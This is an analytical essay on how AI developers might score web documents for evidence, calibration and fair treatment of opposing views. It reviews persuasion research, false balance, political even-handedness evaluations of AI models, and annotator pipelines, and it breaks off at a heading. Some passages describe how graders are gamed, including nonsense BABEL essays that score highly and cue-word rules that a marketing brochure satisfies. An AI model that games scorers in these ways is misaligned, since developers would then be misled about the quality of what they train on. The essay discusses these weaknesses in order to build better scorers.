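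In a political version, a liberal poses as a conservative and answers questions alongside real conservatives, while conservative judges try to pick out the impostor. Conservatives then try to pass as liberals before liberal judges. If the judges do no better than chance, the impostor can state the view as its holders do.

A developer could adapt this to documents by taking the passage that describes an opposing view, removing phrases such as "critics argue", and mixing it with passages by people who hold the view. Judges who oppose the speed limit would immediately pick out the line about children's lives. Recruiting judges from every side of every dispute would be impractical for a whole corpus, but a few thousand judgments could help train or check an automated scorer. A model could also act as the judge, although it might accept the same caricatures as the writer if both had learned them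 from the same web pages.

An impostor can pass the test by copying the slang, anger and weak arguments of typical supporters, without stating the strongest case for their view. The test therefore fits the second level best, and fits the third only if the judges are well informed and also say whether an important argument is missing.

### Honest disclosure or a sales technique?

A two-sided text presents at least one argument against its own conclusion. There are good reasons to think such texts are more honest. Writers can't as easily mislead readers by omission when the opposing evidence is on the page. Looking for objections can also show writers that they are wrong before they publish.

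Skilled persuaders present the other side too, because doing so can make their message more persuasive. In a 1991 meta-analysis, Mike Allen found that two-sided messages persuade people better than one-sided ones if they refute the opposing arguments, and worse if they only mention them. Daniel O'Keefe found the same pattern in 1999, using 107 studies with about 20,000 participants. Compared with one-sided messages, the average correlation with persuasion was about 0.08 for messages that refuted the other side and −0.05 for messages that only mentioned it.

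These effects are small. If half of all readers are persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 means that the two-sided version persuades about 54% of its readers and the one-sided version 46%. When the two-sided version only mentions the other side, it persuades 47.5% and the one-sided version 52.5%. But even a small advantage makes the technique worth using for someone who writes to millions of people.

Refutation can also protect readers against arguments they have not yet heard. In experiments in the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire found that people who had read weak attacks on a belief, together with replies, were harder to persuade when they later met stronger attacks. He compared this to vaccination. Refutation can protect people from false claims in this way, but refuting a straw man could also protect a false belief by teaching readers to dismiss the real objection.

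The presence of a rebuttal is therefore weak evidence of honesty. A concession that the writer doesn't refute may be better evidence, since on average it makes a message slightly less persuasive. Advertising is an exception, as O'Keefe found that advertisements which admitted a drawback without refuting it were about as persuasive as one-sided ones, and people found them more credible. The antacid manufacturer could admit that its tablets taste of chalk without making its advertisement less persuasive. A scorer should ask whether the concession matters to the conclusion. In this case it doesn't, because taste has no bearing on whether the tablets cure ulcers.

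### When balance misleads

False balance means giving views equal standing when the evidence for them is very unequal. The best-known study, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004), examined 636 articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation explained it. Another 35% covered both but emphasised the human contribution. The rest were split almost evenly between those that stressed doubts about the human contribution and those that presented only that contribution.

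Equal attention was a much worse summary of the science in 2002 than in 1988. In 1990, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, still expected unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect to take a decade or more. By 2001 it had concluded that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. The study's criticism is therefore strongest for the later articles. Newspapers have since changed. A 2021 study of coverage in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019 found that about 90% of articles represented the human contribution accurately.

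False balance can mislead even readers who have the correct numbers. In experiments published in 2016, Derek Koehler showed people how many members of an expert panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. These participants perceived less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the counts, and distinguished less clearly between questions with and without a strong consensus. On the high-consensus questions, they were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. A scorer therefore can't assume that one accurate sentence about the consensus cancels out false balance in the rest of a document.

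Under Wikipedia's due weight policy, articles should represent all significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. A view held by a tiny minority may get no space. The policy's example is the article on the Earth, which doesn't directly mention modern support for a flat Earth.

The due weight rule works well for an encyclopedia, whose editors would otherwise have to settle scientific disputes themselves. But a view's prominence may not match the strength of its evidence. Marshall and Warren's claim that bacteria cause ulcers had few supporters at first, and proportional coverage would have given it little space. A scorer that applied the rule to their papers would penalise them for arguing a correct minority view. Due weight is a sensible standard for texts that summarise a field, but a text that argues for an unpopular view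 should get credit for saying that the view is unpopular and explaining why most experts disagree.

### Why a scorer needs a view of the evidence

Consider this template:

> Many researchers believe that ___. Others disagree and point to studies of their own. The question remains open.

Two passages can present a claim as disputed in identical words, except for the claim itself. If the claim is "moderate increases in the minimum wage reduce employment", the passage is a reasonable summary of a long dispute among economists. If it is "smoking causes lung cancer", the passage is manufactured doubt. A scorer that uses only wording and structure has to give both passages the same score. To separate them, it needs information about how strong the evidence is on each side.

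A large language model can correctly classify smoking and many other famous questions as settled or open. It is less reliable on a local planning dispute or a recent finding, and its errors would matter more than a single reader's. If an annotator model wrongly treated an open question as settled, it would mark down every page that took the minority view seriously, and developers would then train new models on a corpus with fewer such pages. It is safer to penalise false balance only when the evidence was clearly one-sided at the time the author wrote. For other questions, a scorer can still assess whether the author states opposing views accurately and answers them.

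Evidence alone can't settle disputes about values. Two people can agree that a 20 mph limit would prevent six injuries a year and add two minutes to each journey, and still disagree about whether it is worth it. A scorer should treat the factual and value questions separately. It can check the number of injuries against the evidence, but on whether the limit is worth it, it should judge only whether the writer describes the other side's values and reasons in a form that side would accept. The writer doesn't have to be neutral, and a good opinion piece can get full marks.

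In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes a standard for AI answers that could also apply to neutral explainers. People on each side judge whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. As many as possible on each side should approve, and the approval rate should be the same on both sides. If 80% of one side and 40% of the other approve of one draft, while 60% of each side approve of a second, the standard favours the second, even though average approval is the same.

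This rule works poorly when one side is wrong about the facts. If people who believe that vaccines cause autism approve only of pages that call the question open, a page can gain their approval only by misleading everyone else. Stray intends the rule for controversial topics, so somebody has to decide whether a topic is controversial because people's values differ or because one side rejects good evidence.

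### How AI developers score their own models

AI companies already measure fairness to opposing views in their models' answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as persuasive essays for and against a policy. A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two answers to judge whether one is better or they are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%. The grader also measures how often answers acknowledge opposing perspectives and how often the tested model refuses.

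| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less | 9% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less | 9% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini ranked first for even-handedness, though its answers acknowledged opposing views no more often than Llama's did. Treating two sides equally across a pair of answers is evidently different from presenting both sides in each answer. Only the second applies directly to a training document, because such a document isn't paired with one for the opposite side.

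The measure of opposing perspectives in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* also has a flaw that a document scorer should avoid. It merges hedging with fair treatment of opposing views and measures both through the wording that signals them. The grader looks for "hedging language", which includes opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats. It scores each answer from 1, for a clear and confident argument, to 5, for one so hedged that its position is hard to make out, and scores of 4 and 5 count as acknowledging other views. An essay that states an objection fairly and refutes it with confidence could therefore score lower than one that merely sounds unsure.

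Graders can also disagree about what fairness requires. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But most pairs of answers were even-handed, so the models would often agree by chance, and their kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.55. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes some of the disagreement to pairs in which one answer said little more than that the issue was complex and people had different perspectives. GPT-5 sometimes passed these pairs, but Sonnet marked them down because that answer didn't engage with the request.

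Later Claude models have scored close to the maximum. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% even-handedness without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model normally receives), up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic reported 99% for three more models in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That site ran its own 36 prompt pairs through two of those models, and a judge model from another company rated 34 to 36 pairs even-handed. Scores are now too high for the evaluation to distinguish the best models.

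A higher score isn't always better. Some prompts ask what research supports a position. If much more research supports one side than the other, an honest model should give a stronger answer for that side, and the grader may then mark the pair as uneven. Anthropic says it wants Claude to pass the ideological Turing test, but grading two answers as similarly helpful doesn't show that either side would recognise its own view in them.

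OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores each answer separately, which makes it easier to adapt to documents. The test has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics from five political angles that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides asymmetrically, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. The models were least objective on emotionally charged liberal prompts.

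OpenAI counts asymmetric coverage as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user hasn't asked for one side. The first condition means a model isn't penalized for declining to give equal time to a baseless claim. It also means the grader, GPT-5, has to judge which viewpoints are legitimate, so any mistake it shares with the model under test will go unnoticed.

Outside tests have reached conflicting conclusions. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a *Washington Post* test in which the model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every question with only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts on Swedish political issues, in which GPT stood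 out for mostly neutral and balanced writing. Much of the difference may come from the topics and tasks, since the *Post* asked about divisive issues in American politics, while the Swedish researchers set 77 kinds of writing task, including analyses and social media posts. Neither kind of count can separate political bias from cases where the evidence favours one side.

Developers could use paired prompts to test a document scorer for political bias. They would write pairs of essays that argue opposite sides of a value dispute with equally good evidence and equally fair treatment of opponents, then check that the scorer gives both essays in each pair the same score. They would also need pairs about settled facts, where the essay on the wrong side should score lower even though its structure and tone match the other essay's.

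## From a rubric to scores for a whole corpus

A corpus contains too many documents for people to score, and running the strongest models on all of them would be too expensive. Developers therefore usually write a rubric, which sets out what earns each score, and have a strong model apply it to a sample of documents. They then train a much smaller annotator model to reproduce those scores and run it on the whole corpus. Finally, they turn the scores into sampling weights, which determine how often each document appears in training.

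Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, describe the first four steps in detail and leave the fifth to whoever uses their scores.

### Writing the rubric

The propella-1 models label each document with 18 properties, such as its length, subject, educational value, commercial bias and reasoning. A developer can combine these, for example to keep only well-reasoned pages with no marketing. A single quality score doesn't allow this, because a page's strengths can offset a fault. Idahl and colleagues found pages of pure marketing in the top quality tier of Nemotron-CC, a large web collection sorted by a single score.

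The rubric is about 8,000 words and took around two weeks to write. It defines the levels of each property, usually with examples, and includes rules for borderline cases. For instance, a bare numerical answer to a maths problem counts as minimal reasoning, but a solution that shows its intermediate equations gets the top level. The team kept only properties that would help filter documents. None of the 18 properties is one of the three epistemic virtues, although a few overlap with them.

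### Checking one model against another

Several frontier models labeled a varied sample of documents using the full rubric, and Idahl and colleagues trained three annotators on these labels, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Training each annotator took a few hours on four GPUs. A general-purpose model needs a prompt of about 14,000 tokens for this task, while the trained annotators need only about 800 because they learned the rubric from examples.

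The team then tested the annotators on 3,000 documents, using labels from Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the reference. The largest annotator scored 0.779, where 1 means perfect agreement. This doesn't mean that it got 78% of the labels right. The figure averages 17 properties, leaving out a one-sentence summary, and combines three measures:

- Eleven properties have ordered levels. For these, the measure is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts an error of two levels four times as heavily as an error of one.
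- Five properties allow several labels at once. The measure is the number of labels that both models chose, divided by the number that either chose.
- One property is a yes-or-no question about personal information, measured by F1.

The average includes properties as simple as length, so it doesn't show how well the annotator judges reasoning.

The more serious limitation is that another model, not people, produced the reference labels. The 0.779 measures how closely the annotator, a small model, imitates Gemini 3 Pro. If Gemini and the models that labelled the training documents all mistake a scholarly tone for careful reasoning, the annotator will get a higher score by making the same mistake. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement could hide shared errors. People labelled only a few documents, which commercial models had refused to process.

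*Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) started with human scores instead. Fifteen annotators scored 511 documents for educational value from 0 to 5, with three people scoring each document. At least two of the three agreed on 78.5% of documents, compared with the 44% expected from random scoring. The annotators needed a training session first because some had misunderstood the task in a pilot, despite written instructions. The team then chose its labelling models by how closely their rankings of the documents matched the human rankings.

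That required only about 1,500 human judgments. A similar set for epistemic virtues would take longer to produce, since human annotators would have to open the cited sources, but a developer would need it to check whether the labelling model was applying the rubric correctly and to set cut-offs. Ali and colleagues found that annotators trained on labels from the model Gemma gave higher scores on average than those trained on labels from Mistral or Llama. A rule such as "keep everything above 3" would therefore select different amounts of text depending on the labelling model, so keeping a fixed percentage is safer.

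### Running the annotator on everything

On a single H100 GPU, the largest propella-1 model processes 27 documents a second, or a million in 10.3 hours. At that rate, the 9.7 billion web documents left after deduplication for *Olmo 3* would take about 100,000 GPU-hours, or a little over four days on 1,000 GPUs. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset from the company Essential AI, already has labels in 12 categories for 23.6 billion documents. A model with half a billion parameters produced the labels in about 90,000 GPU-hours.

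Scoring a whole corpus is therefore practical if the annotator reads only the documents themselves. Some annotators save more time by reading only part of each document. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) compared a fast classifier that reads at most 512 tokens with a slower language model. The classifier was only 2.1% less accurate at judging how quickly a document's information goes out of date, which is usually clear from the opening paragraphs, but 17.4% less accurate at identifying the type of document, which can depend on the whole text.

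Epistemic virtues are more like document type in this respect, since a caveat or an answer to an objection may come pages after the claim. An annotator should therefore read the whole document, which propella-1 can do for documents of up to about 64,000 tokens. The annotator also needs the addresses of any links, which software often drops when it converts web pages to plain text.

### What the "reasoning indicators" property rewards

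Of the 18 properties in propella-1, "reasoning indicators" comes closest to the epistemic virtues. It has five levels: none, minimal, basic reasoning, explanatory and analytical. An explanatory text makes clear how or why something happens. An analytical text has a multi-step argument, draws conclusions from evidence and "considers multiple perspectives or variables".

A text can reach this top level without showing either of the two virtues it seems to cover. The word "or" means that an analysis of several variables qualifies even if it never mentions an opposing view. The rubric also includes a short decision tree that assigns the top level to any proof, derivation or multi-step argument with intermediate claims, without checking whether the premises are true or whether the sources support them.

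The level below is easier to reach. Under a heading about automation, the rubric lists cue words such as "because", "therefore", "thus" and "hence". A text with at least five of them per 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, counts as at least explanatory. The antacid manufacturer could write:

> Excess acid causes ulcers. Our tablet therefore treats the cause, because it neutralises acid. Thus the stomach can heal, and hence the pain stops for good. We conclude that every patient should take it.

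This passage contains five of the listed cues in fewer than 40 words. It might also count as analytical, since each step leads to the next. But the first premise is false for most ulcers, and nothing in the passage shows that the tablet has ever healed one.

The labelling models read the whole rubric, so they may rarely have relied on the word count. The rule also works in only one direction, because a text without cue words can still reach any level by explaining things well. Idahl and colleagues designed the property to find text rich in reasoning, which is a reasonable goal for training a model to reason, but the property doesn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

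Scoring commercial bias would do more to identify the brochure. That rubric includes whether a text mentions alternatives and drawbacks, and its worst level is "pure marketing". Requiring both strong reasoning and little commercial bias would probably exclude the brochure, but not an academic paper that lacks substance and isn't selling anything.

### QuRating, DataMan and Meta-rater

Three earlier projects trained language models on the documents they selected. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts on four qualities: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise needed to understand the text. They then trained an annotator to give each text a score *s* that fits these choices under the Bradley–Terry model, with exp(*s*) as the text's strength.

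GPT-3.5 seemed to be better at comparing texts than at grading them. On ten documents that researchers had ranked by writing style, its comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the researchers' order, and its individual grades had 0.61. Ten documents is a small test, and the gap may be smaller for current models. Comparisons are also a poor fit for epistemic virtues, because many documents don't have them at all. If a model has to decide which of two recipes treats opposing views more fairly, its answer is meaningless but still affects the scores.

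Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DataMan*, had GPT-4 grade each document from 1 to 5 on 14 criteria. They found the criteria by showing GPT-4 documents that a language model had predicted unusually well or badly and asking it to explain why. The criteria's names can be misleading. A text scores well on "accuracy" mainly if it has few errors of grammar, spelling and reference, and on "professionalism" if it uses a lot of technical terms correctly, so the manufacturer's brochure could do well on both.

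Peng and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators more than 95% of the time. But this test used only 20 documents, chosen because they differed clearly in quality. The good and bad examples also came from different genres, so a scorer that only recognised genres would have passed. For accuracy, the good examples came from sources such as academic journals and technical manuals, and the bad ones from social media, personal blogs and informal emails.

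*Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng et al., 2025) combines 25 scores, including the four from QuRating and four new ones for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. The reasoning prompt mentions evidence and viewpoints only in examples. It awards points for complexity, and the top level is for interdisciplinary work such as "complex mathematical models". So a short page that cites three good trials to show that smoking causes cancer would score lower than an elaborate theory with no evidence. Under the cleanliness prompt, a clean text should not contain links, which could penalise writers for linking to their sources.

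| Project | What the strong model did | How the scores determined the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Wettig and colleagues | Compared 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four qualities | Random sampling that favoured high scores |
| Peng and colleagues | Graded documents from 1 to 5 on 14 criteria | Sampling by rating, with a fixed mix of sources and subjects |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Graded 500,000 documents on four new qualities | Ranking by a weighted sum of 25 scores |

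Neither these schemes nor propella-1 measures calibration, meaning whether a writer's confidence fits the evidence. Some of the rubrics do include evidence and differing viewpoints, usually as an example or as one part of a broader level. A developer who wants to select for calibration will have to write that part of the rubric from scratch.

### Turning scores into weights

The simplest rule is to keep the documents with the highest scores. Wettig and colleagues also tried a softer rule, in which the chance of choosing document *i* is

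P(*i*) ∝ exp(*sᵢ* ÷ τ)

The setting τ (tau) is called the temperature. The scores were first rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, so at a temperature of 2, a document two standard deviations above the average is exp(1), or about 2.7, times as likely to be drawn as an average one. At a temperature of 1, it is 7.4 times as likely. As the temperature approaches 0, the rule amounts to keeping only the top scorers, and at very high temperatures it becomes random selection.

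They used each rule to choose 30 billion tokens from a collection of 260 billion and trained a small model on each selection. For educational value, keeping the top-scoring text and sampling at a temperature of 2 both averaged 46.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for random selection. But the model trained on only the top-scoring text was much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 10.59, compared with 8.91 for sampling and 8.96 for random selection.

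Another reason to use a softer rule for epistemic virtues is that the documents an imperfect scorer rates highest tend to include many it has overrated. Keeping only the top-scoring documents therefore concentrates the scorer's mistakes.

Peng and colleagues made a document's chance of selection proportional to its rating, so a document rated 5 was only 1.25 times as likely to be chosen as one rated 4. They also tried selecting only documents with a single overall score, and using only those rated 5 gave their best model, which averaged 49.1% on the ten benchmarks. This was a fairly weak filter, as 39% of documents in the corpus had a 5 and another 45% had a 4. A developer who plans to repeat only the best 5% of documents needs a rubric that makes finer distinctions among good documents.

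Zhuang and colleagues used a program to find the weights for their 25 scores. They picked weights at random, selected documents by the weighted sum, trained a small model on them and measured its loss, or prediction error, on held-out text. After many rounds, they fitted a program to predict the loss from the weights and used it to search for the best combination. Educational value got the largest weight, at 5.6%. Reasoning came 13th with 4.4%, behind the fraction of words that contain no letters, and writing style got almost no weight.

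The resulting selection raised a small model's average benchmark score by 3.23 points over random selection. However, this method finds whatever helps a model predict the held-out text, which may have nothing to do with honesty. A developer could replace the loss with the score on an honesty test, but small models may perform too poorly on such tests for differences in their scores to mean much.

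### Topic and text type

Filtering documents by a score for one quality can change which subjects the training data covers. FineWeb-Edu, a web collection from 2024, made the annotator pipeline popular. Its creators had a Llama model grade a sample of pages for educational value and trained a small classifier on the grades. According to Idahl and colleagues, the collection matched the next-best open dataset on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about an eighth of the training tokens. But the creators' analysis showed that the filter favoured topics such as education, history and science and removed entertainment, business and travel.

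Wettig and colleagues measured a similar effect on web pages in which people and organisations describe themselves. They sampled 10% of the pages, so a group that the scores neither favoured nor disfavoured would keep 10% of its pages. When they sampled by required expertise, postdoctoral fellows kept 22% and quilters 6%. They also found that some pages with high scores for educational value were about schools or universities but didn't teach anything. A scorer for epistemic virtues could make a similar mistake by rewarding pages for being about evidence, such as a law firm's guide to what courts will admit.

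If nearly all the upweighted text is about science, a model may see few examples of careful reasoning about hotels or football. Ranking documents within each topic would prevent most of this, but it would not prevent a shift towards certain types of text. Idahl and colleagues found about 12 times as much analytical content in a collection of German PDFs as in ordinary German web pages, so selecting for analytical content would bring in many more PDFs.

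Such a shift can matter in itself. Idahl and colleagues cite research by Amanda Myntti and others, who found that selecting documents by text type, such as narrative or instructions, can improve or harm a model. If a model changed after training on documents with high virtue scores, the cause could be the extra reports and papers rather than their reasoning. To rule this out, a developer could train a second model on documents with the same mix of topics and text types but ordinary scores.

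### A rubric for the three virtues

A rubric for epistemic virtues could have three parts, each scored from 0 to 3:

| Score | Evidence | Wording | Opposing views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The main claims have no relevant source or reason | The main claims are far too confident or far too doubtful | The writer ignores or caricatures an important objection, or presents a settled question as open |
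| 1 | Some main claims have relevant support | Confidence fits the evidence for some main claims | The writer mentions the main objection but doesn't explain it |
| 2 | Most main claims have relevant support that a reader could check | Confidence fits the evidence for most main claims, including the headline | The writer states the main objection accurately |
| 3 | All main claims have strong support that a reader could check | Confidence fits the evidence throughout, and the writer identifies the main uncertainty | The writer gives the objection in its strongest form, then answers it or concedes what is right in it |
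| Not applicable | The text makes no claims that need support | The text makes no claims that could be doubtful | Informed people don't disagree about the subject |

The levels refer to the main claims because a page can support its minor claims well and its conclusion badly. The rubric has no list of cue words. A labelling model should have to quote the passage it based each score on so people can check its work.

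Recipes and fiction would usually get "not applicable" in all three columns and should then keep their normal weight in the training data. The label should depend on what a text claims, not its genre, so a recipe that promises to cure cancer would get scores, as other health pages do. Pages whose references the scorer can't open need their own label too, like the "indeterminate" value that Varshney and colleagues use for documents they can't classify.

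To get one number per document, a developer could add the three scores or take the lowest. Taking the lowest is better because doing well on one virtue doesn't repair a failure on another. Consider a report on a new drug that cites several trials accurately and describes each result with care, but leaves out the largest trial, which found no benefit. It might score 3, 3 and 0, while a plainer article that handles all three virtues reasonably well scores 2, 2 and 2. Both add up to 6, though only the report would mislead its readers. Taking the lowest score gives the report 0 and the article 2.

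Using the minimum means that a scoring error on any one part can fail a good document. If a sound document has a 90% chance of passing each part, and the errors are independent, it passes all three 73% of the time. A hollow document with a 50% chance on each part would pass all three only 12.5% of the time. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, since a scholarly tone could inflate all three scores at once, and more hollow documents would then pass.

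Strict filters can also narrow what a model learns. Varshney and colleagues found that filters requiring several properties at once favoured mathematical reasoning and coding, while filters accepting documents with any one of those properties better preserved factual knowledge. This is less of a problem if developers keep every document in the corpus and use the minimum only to decide which ones to repeat.

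### When sound documents are rare

Even a fairly accurate scorer can select mostly the wrong documents if the right ones are rare. Suppose a corpus has one million documents of equal length. Of these, 2% are sound, meaning they have all three virtues, and 8% are hollow but written in an academic register. The scorer flags 90% of the sound documents, 30% of the hollow ones and 1% of the rest, and the developer includes each flagged document five times.

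| Group | Documents | Flagged | Copies in the training data | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20,000 | 18,000 | 92,000 | 2% | 7.6% |
| Academic but hollow | 80,000 | 24,000 | 176,000 | 8% | 14.6% |
| Everything else | 900,000 | 9,000 | 936,000 | 90% | 77.7% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 51,000 | 1,204,000 | 100% | 100% |

Only 18,000 of the 51,000 flagged documents (35%) are sound. The scorer is far more likely to flag a sound document than a hollow one, but there are four times as many hollow ones. Repeating the flagged documents nearly quadruples the share of sound text and nearly doubles the share of hollow text, which still leaves almost two hollow documents for every sound one.

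Finding more of the sound documents would hardly help. If the scorer flagged all of them, the sound share of flagged documents would rise only from 35% to 38%. If the scorer instead cut the proportion of hollow documents it flags from 30% to 5%, that share would rise to 58%. Hollow text would still grow slightly, from 8% to 8.5% of the training data, because repeating flagged documents increases the share of any group that the scorer flags at an above-average rate. To keep hollow text from growing, the scorer would have to flag fewer than about 3% of hollow documents.

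A developer needs human labels to estimate these rates, but labelling a random sample is inefficient because, with these proportions, 500 documents would include only about ten sound ones. Ali and colleagues similarly tried to collect 100 documents for each educational score, but found only 11 with the top score among about 450,000 that a model had labelled. The sample should therefore include extra documents that the scorer rates highly, along with academic-looking ones that people have found to be hollow.

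A stronger model can remove many of the mistakes by opening some of the references in the 51,000 flagged documents. Suppose it keeps 80% of the sound documents and 10% of the others. About 17,700 remain, and 81% of them are sound. After the developer repeats these documents five times, sound text makes up 7.2% of the training data, nearly as much as before, and hollow text makes up 8.4% instead of 14.6%.

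## Whether raters reward substance or an academic manner

The number of hollow documents that a scorer flags depends on how its raters respond to an academic manner, meaning the vocabulary, tone and layout of scholarly writing. Researchers have tested this by changing how a text sounds but not its content, or by giving raters texts with no real content. In these experiments, manner influenced both people and language models, but it didn't always raise the scores they gave.

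### An equation that meant nothing

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested 200 people who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research reports. They read the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, and judged the quality of the research. Eriksson had added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts. It contained an equation that made no sense there. According to Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013), the sentence introduced a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects".

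Participants tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher. Eriksson found no such effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine, who were presumably more likely to notice that the equation didn't belong. The other participants had some reason to trust the equation, since a mathematical model in a genuine paper often does reflect extra work, but they had no way to tell when an equation was only for show. A test of one equation in two abstracts can't show how large the effect is elsewhere. Still, developers should expect an academic manner to matter most on subjects their raters can't check, and a web corpus covers far more subjects than any rater knows.

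### Nonsense essays and machine graders

Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped create the BABEL Generator, a program that writes grammatical essays full of keywords but almost empty of meaning. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* describes how Perelman pasted one into MY Access!, a writing tutorial program with the same scoring technology as a business school entrance exam. The essay scored 5.4 out of 6, which put it in the 90th percentile, according to Education Week (2014). In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman reports that such essays received consistently high scores on every grading platform tested. One was e-rater, which supplied one of the two scores for each essay in the Graduate Record Exam, a test for graduate school applicants.

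However, Business Insider also mentions a 2012 University of Akron study that found little difference between machine and human scores across large batches of ordinary essays. Students who use long words and correct grammar often argue well too, so a grader that measures vocabulary and grammar can predict human marks. BABEL essays have the vocabulary but no argument, so a scorer's agreement with people on a random sample of documents is weak evidence of how it treats essays like these.

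The company behind e-rater responded with a detector. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) found that software could flag BABEL essays without adversely affecting a large set of genuine ones, and warned that BABEL was just one way to game a grader. A current language model would probably recognise such gibberish easily, but the antacid manufacturer's brochure is harder to catch because each of its sentences makes sense.

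### Confident wording hides errors from people

Annotators who rate chatbot answers face a similar problem, because checking facts takes much more effort than forming an impression. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5. Another group marked ten types of error in the same texts. Factual errors lowered the quality ratings, but much less than refusals to answer did.

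The researchers also included some answers to the wrong question. An answer about bicycles can be accurate even if the user asked about bread, and annotators had instructions to judge facts independently of the question. Annotators still marked more factual errors in these answers, probably because they already had a poor impression of them.

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to sound either assertive or cautious, or to use either complex or simple language. Crowdworkers rated 1,500 of the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, with more missed in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which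 left less room for mistakes.

Overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. These correlations don't show the direction of the effect, since people may hear an answer as confident because it is good. Complex language didn't mislead annotators about facts the way confidence did. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the complex answers, while the crowdworkers' error counts hardly changed. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, so their counts may not be fully neutral.

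### Hedged answers and model judges

Most language models of 2024 penalised hedging when they judged other models' answers. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), GPT-4o inserted phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" into answers without changing their content. Five models then judged the answers. In one task, the judge saw a question, the correct answer and another model's answer, and only had to decide whether the model's answer was correct.

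GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they had no added phrases, but only 73.7% when they contained hedges. The smallest judge, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, accepted 95.0% without added phrases and 47.8% with hedges. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged. Confident phrases had a much smaller effect than hedges on most judges.

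The researchers also had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 compare answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons, but only 22.8% when the researchers added hedges to its answers and left the weaker model's unchanged.

Hedges made almost no difference to human judges. Nine people did the first task on a sample of 100 answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with them. This is compatible with Hosking and colleagues' results because these judges had the correct answers, whereas the crowdworkers had to find errors themselves.

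The models may have been partly right to penalize hedging. The researchers added hedges whether or not an answer was doubtful, so one answer expressed uncertainty about whether 53 is the first prime number above 50. That is poor calibration, and a judge could fairly prefer the same answer without the hedge. But a judge makes a mistake if it rejects a correct answer because of a hedge, or prefers a wrong answer because it sounds certain.

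Newer judges make this mistake much less often. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired right and wrong answers to 500 factual questions, then made the wrong answers sound certain and the right ones hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 99.0% of the time, and two open models about 93%. But the questions had clear answers that the judges may already have known, so hedges could still matter on subjects where a judge knows less, as they did for Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers.

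### Do references impress a model?

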